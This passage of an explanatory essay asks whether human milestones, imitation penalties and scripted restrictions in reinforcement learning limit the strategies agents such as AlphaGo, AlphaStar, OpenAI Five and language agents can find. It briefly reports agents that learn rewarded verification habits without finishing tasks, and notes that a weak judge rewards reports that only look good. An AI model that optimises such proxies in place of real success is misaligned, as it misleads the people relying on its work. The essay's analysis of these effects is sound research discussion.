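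The version that beat the world champions scored 254, but it had far more training, so the 99-point gap doesn't measure how much the extra rewards added. The experiment shows that the rewards made learning faster, but not which agent would have been stronger in the end.

### Which guidance can cap the final policy

Starting from human play doesn't change which policy earns the most reward, so in principle it only affects how quickly the agent learns. But an agent that rarely tries other strategies may stay near its starting point. AlphaGo Master moved far enough from its starting point to beat the top professionals.

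Rewarding an agent for using human strategies can change which policy is best, as the two-route calculation showed, unless the reward follows strict potential-based shaping or training eventually removes it. ADMIRE can update its milestone lists to match a better route, but only after the agent has found that route.

Restrictions can be soft or hard. AlphaStar's penalty for leaving the imitated policy is a soft one. With a common form of this penalty, the best policy for a single choice picks each option with a probability proportional to:

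probability under imitation × e^(expected reward ÷ β)

Here β is the weight of the penalty. Suppose people choose a standard opening 99.9% of the time and win half of those games, while a rare opening wins 70%. With +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the expected rewards are 0 and 0.4. The best policy chooses the rare opening only about 5% of the time if β is 0.1, but about 96% of the time if β is 0.04. At any positive β, it would never choose an opening that had zero probability under the imitated policy.

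A hard restriction takes some choices away from the agent completely. OpenAI Five's heroes bought items and improved their abilities according to fixed scripts, with some random variation in training. The agent therefore could not learn a better buying strategy, and Berner and colleagues believe it could have become stronger without the scripts.

But removing restrictions has risks too. When the agent gained control of a new action, it sometimes quickly learned never to use it, even in the rare situations where it would have helped. AlphaStar would have had the same problem with aircraft. A temporary reward for using the action could help the agent get past the stage of using it badly.

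Human milestones can therefore make a strategy learnable but later keep the agent from finding a better one. AlphaStar needed human examples to make progress within its training budget, while AlphaGo Zero found a corner sequence that no human list could have contained. For a task that an agent almost never solves, it makes sense to start with human milestones and remove them once the agent succeeds regularly.

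### What language agents have shown so far

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure how often language agents trained on human-defined steps find successful strategies that are not in the annotations. Wang and colleagues compare BEACON with imitation, but they report success rates and not the routes the agents took.

*When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) comes closest. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on command-line tasks and tested it on versions of those tasks with an unfamiliar change. Some agents earned a reward only for passing the task's final check. Others also earned a small reward for command patterns the researchers had chosen.

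The extra rewards changed the agents' behavior. In one version, the share of runs in which the agent verified its work after its last change rose from 49.4% to 87.3%, but the agent then declared the task done in only 0.3% of runs. Another version rewarded exploration and completion, and the agent both verified its work and declared it done in 72.2% of runs. But success on the changed tasks rose only from 37.86% to 38.80%, or about ten more successes in 1,120 runs.

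This experiment shows that an agent can learn the steps people recommend and still be hardly any better at finding a new solution. It doesn't show whether a list that describes one route would limit the agent, because the rewarded patterns were general habits.

Departing from human strategies doesn't guarantee improvement either. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) measured how far solutions to machine-learning competitions differed from earlier human ones. GPT-5 explored more unusual solutions than human medal winners did, and moved further from human approaches as it kept working, but this didn't lead to better results. Among the human medallists, those with higher medals had more original solutions, with average originality scores of 0.744 for gold, 0.524 for silver and 0.293 for bronze.

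GPT-5 wasn't trained on milestones in this study, but researchers could apply the same kind of measurement to agents that were, and check whether their more unusual runs were shorter or more reliable.

Agents can also explore more widely without human milestones. In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026), the agent writes a short strategy before it acts. The training program makes the choice of strategy more random than the choice of individual actions, so the agent tries different plans while carrying each one out competently. This could solve the aircraft problem, where random changes to single actions almost never produce a working plan. The method needs no human solutions, but the model must already be able to generate a useful plan.

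### Why games may mislead

When an agent plays against itself, one side nearly always wins, so even a beginner's games contain successes and failures to compare. By contrast, eight attempts to repair a program may all fail. But having a winner isn't always enough. AlphaStar reached a rating of only 149 without human data, perhaps because weak agents can learn to beat each other without discovering strong strategies.

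AlphaGo Zero also learned from more than the final result of each game. Before each move, it used its perfect knowledge of the rules to run 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. The network then learned to predict the moves this search selected, so every move provided a training signal. It played 4.9 million games in its first three days. An office agent can't test emails this way, because it has to send an email to see how people respond and can't then take it back.

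Language agents also can't start from nothing as AlphaGo Zero did, because the models behind them have already learned from human writing. AlphaGo Master is the closer comparison. Its record against professionals suggests that an agent can start from human examples and still surpass people, at least when it can practise against a reliable measure of success.

Many tasks have no such measure. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) describes language agents' rewards as "sometimes unverifiable", and its tests include open-ended social conversations. If a person or a model trained on human preferences has to judge the outcome, human assumptions can limit the agent even without milestones. For example, if the judge can't recognise what makes a report better, that report gets no more reward than one that only looks good.

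A ceiling would also matter more for some tasks than for others. A phone agent can delete a note faster or more reliably than a person, but the result is the same, so it has little to gain from a new strategy. In research, a new strategy may be the main goal. An agent might design an experiment that no annotator had thought of, but training wouldn't reinforce the design unless the reward reflected its quality.
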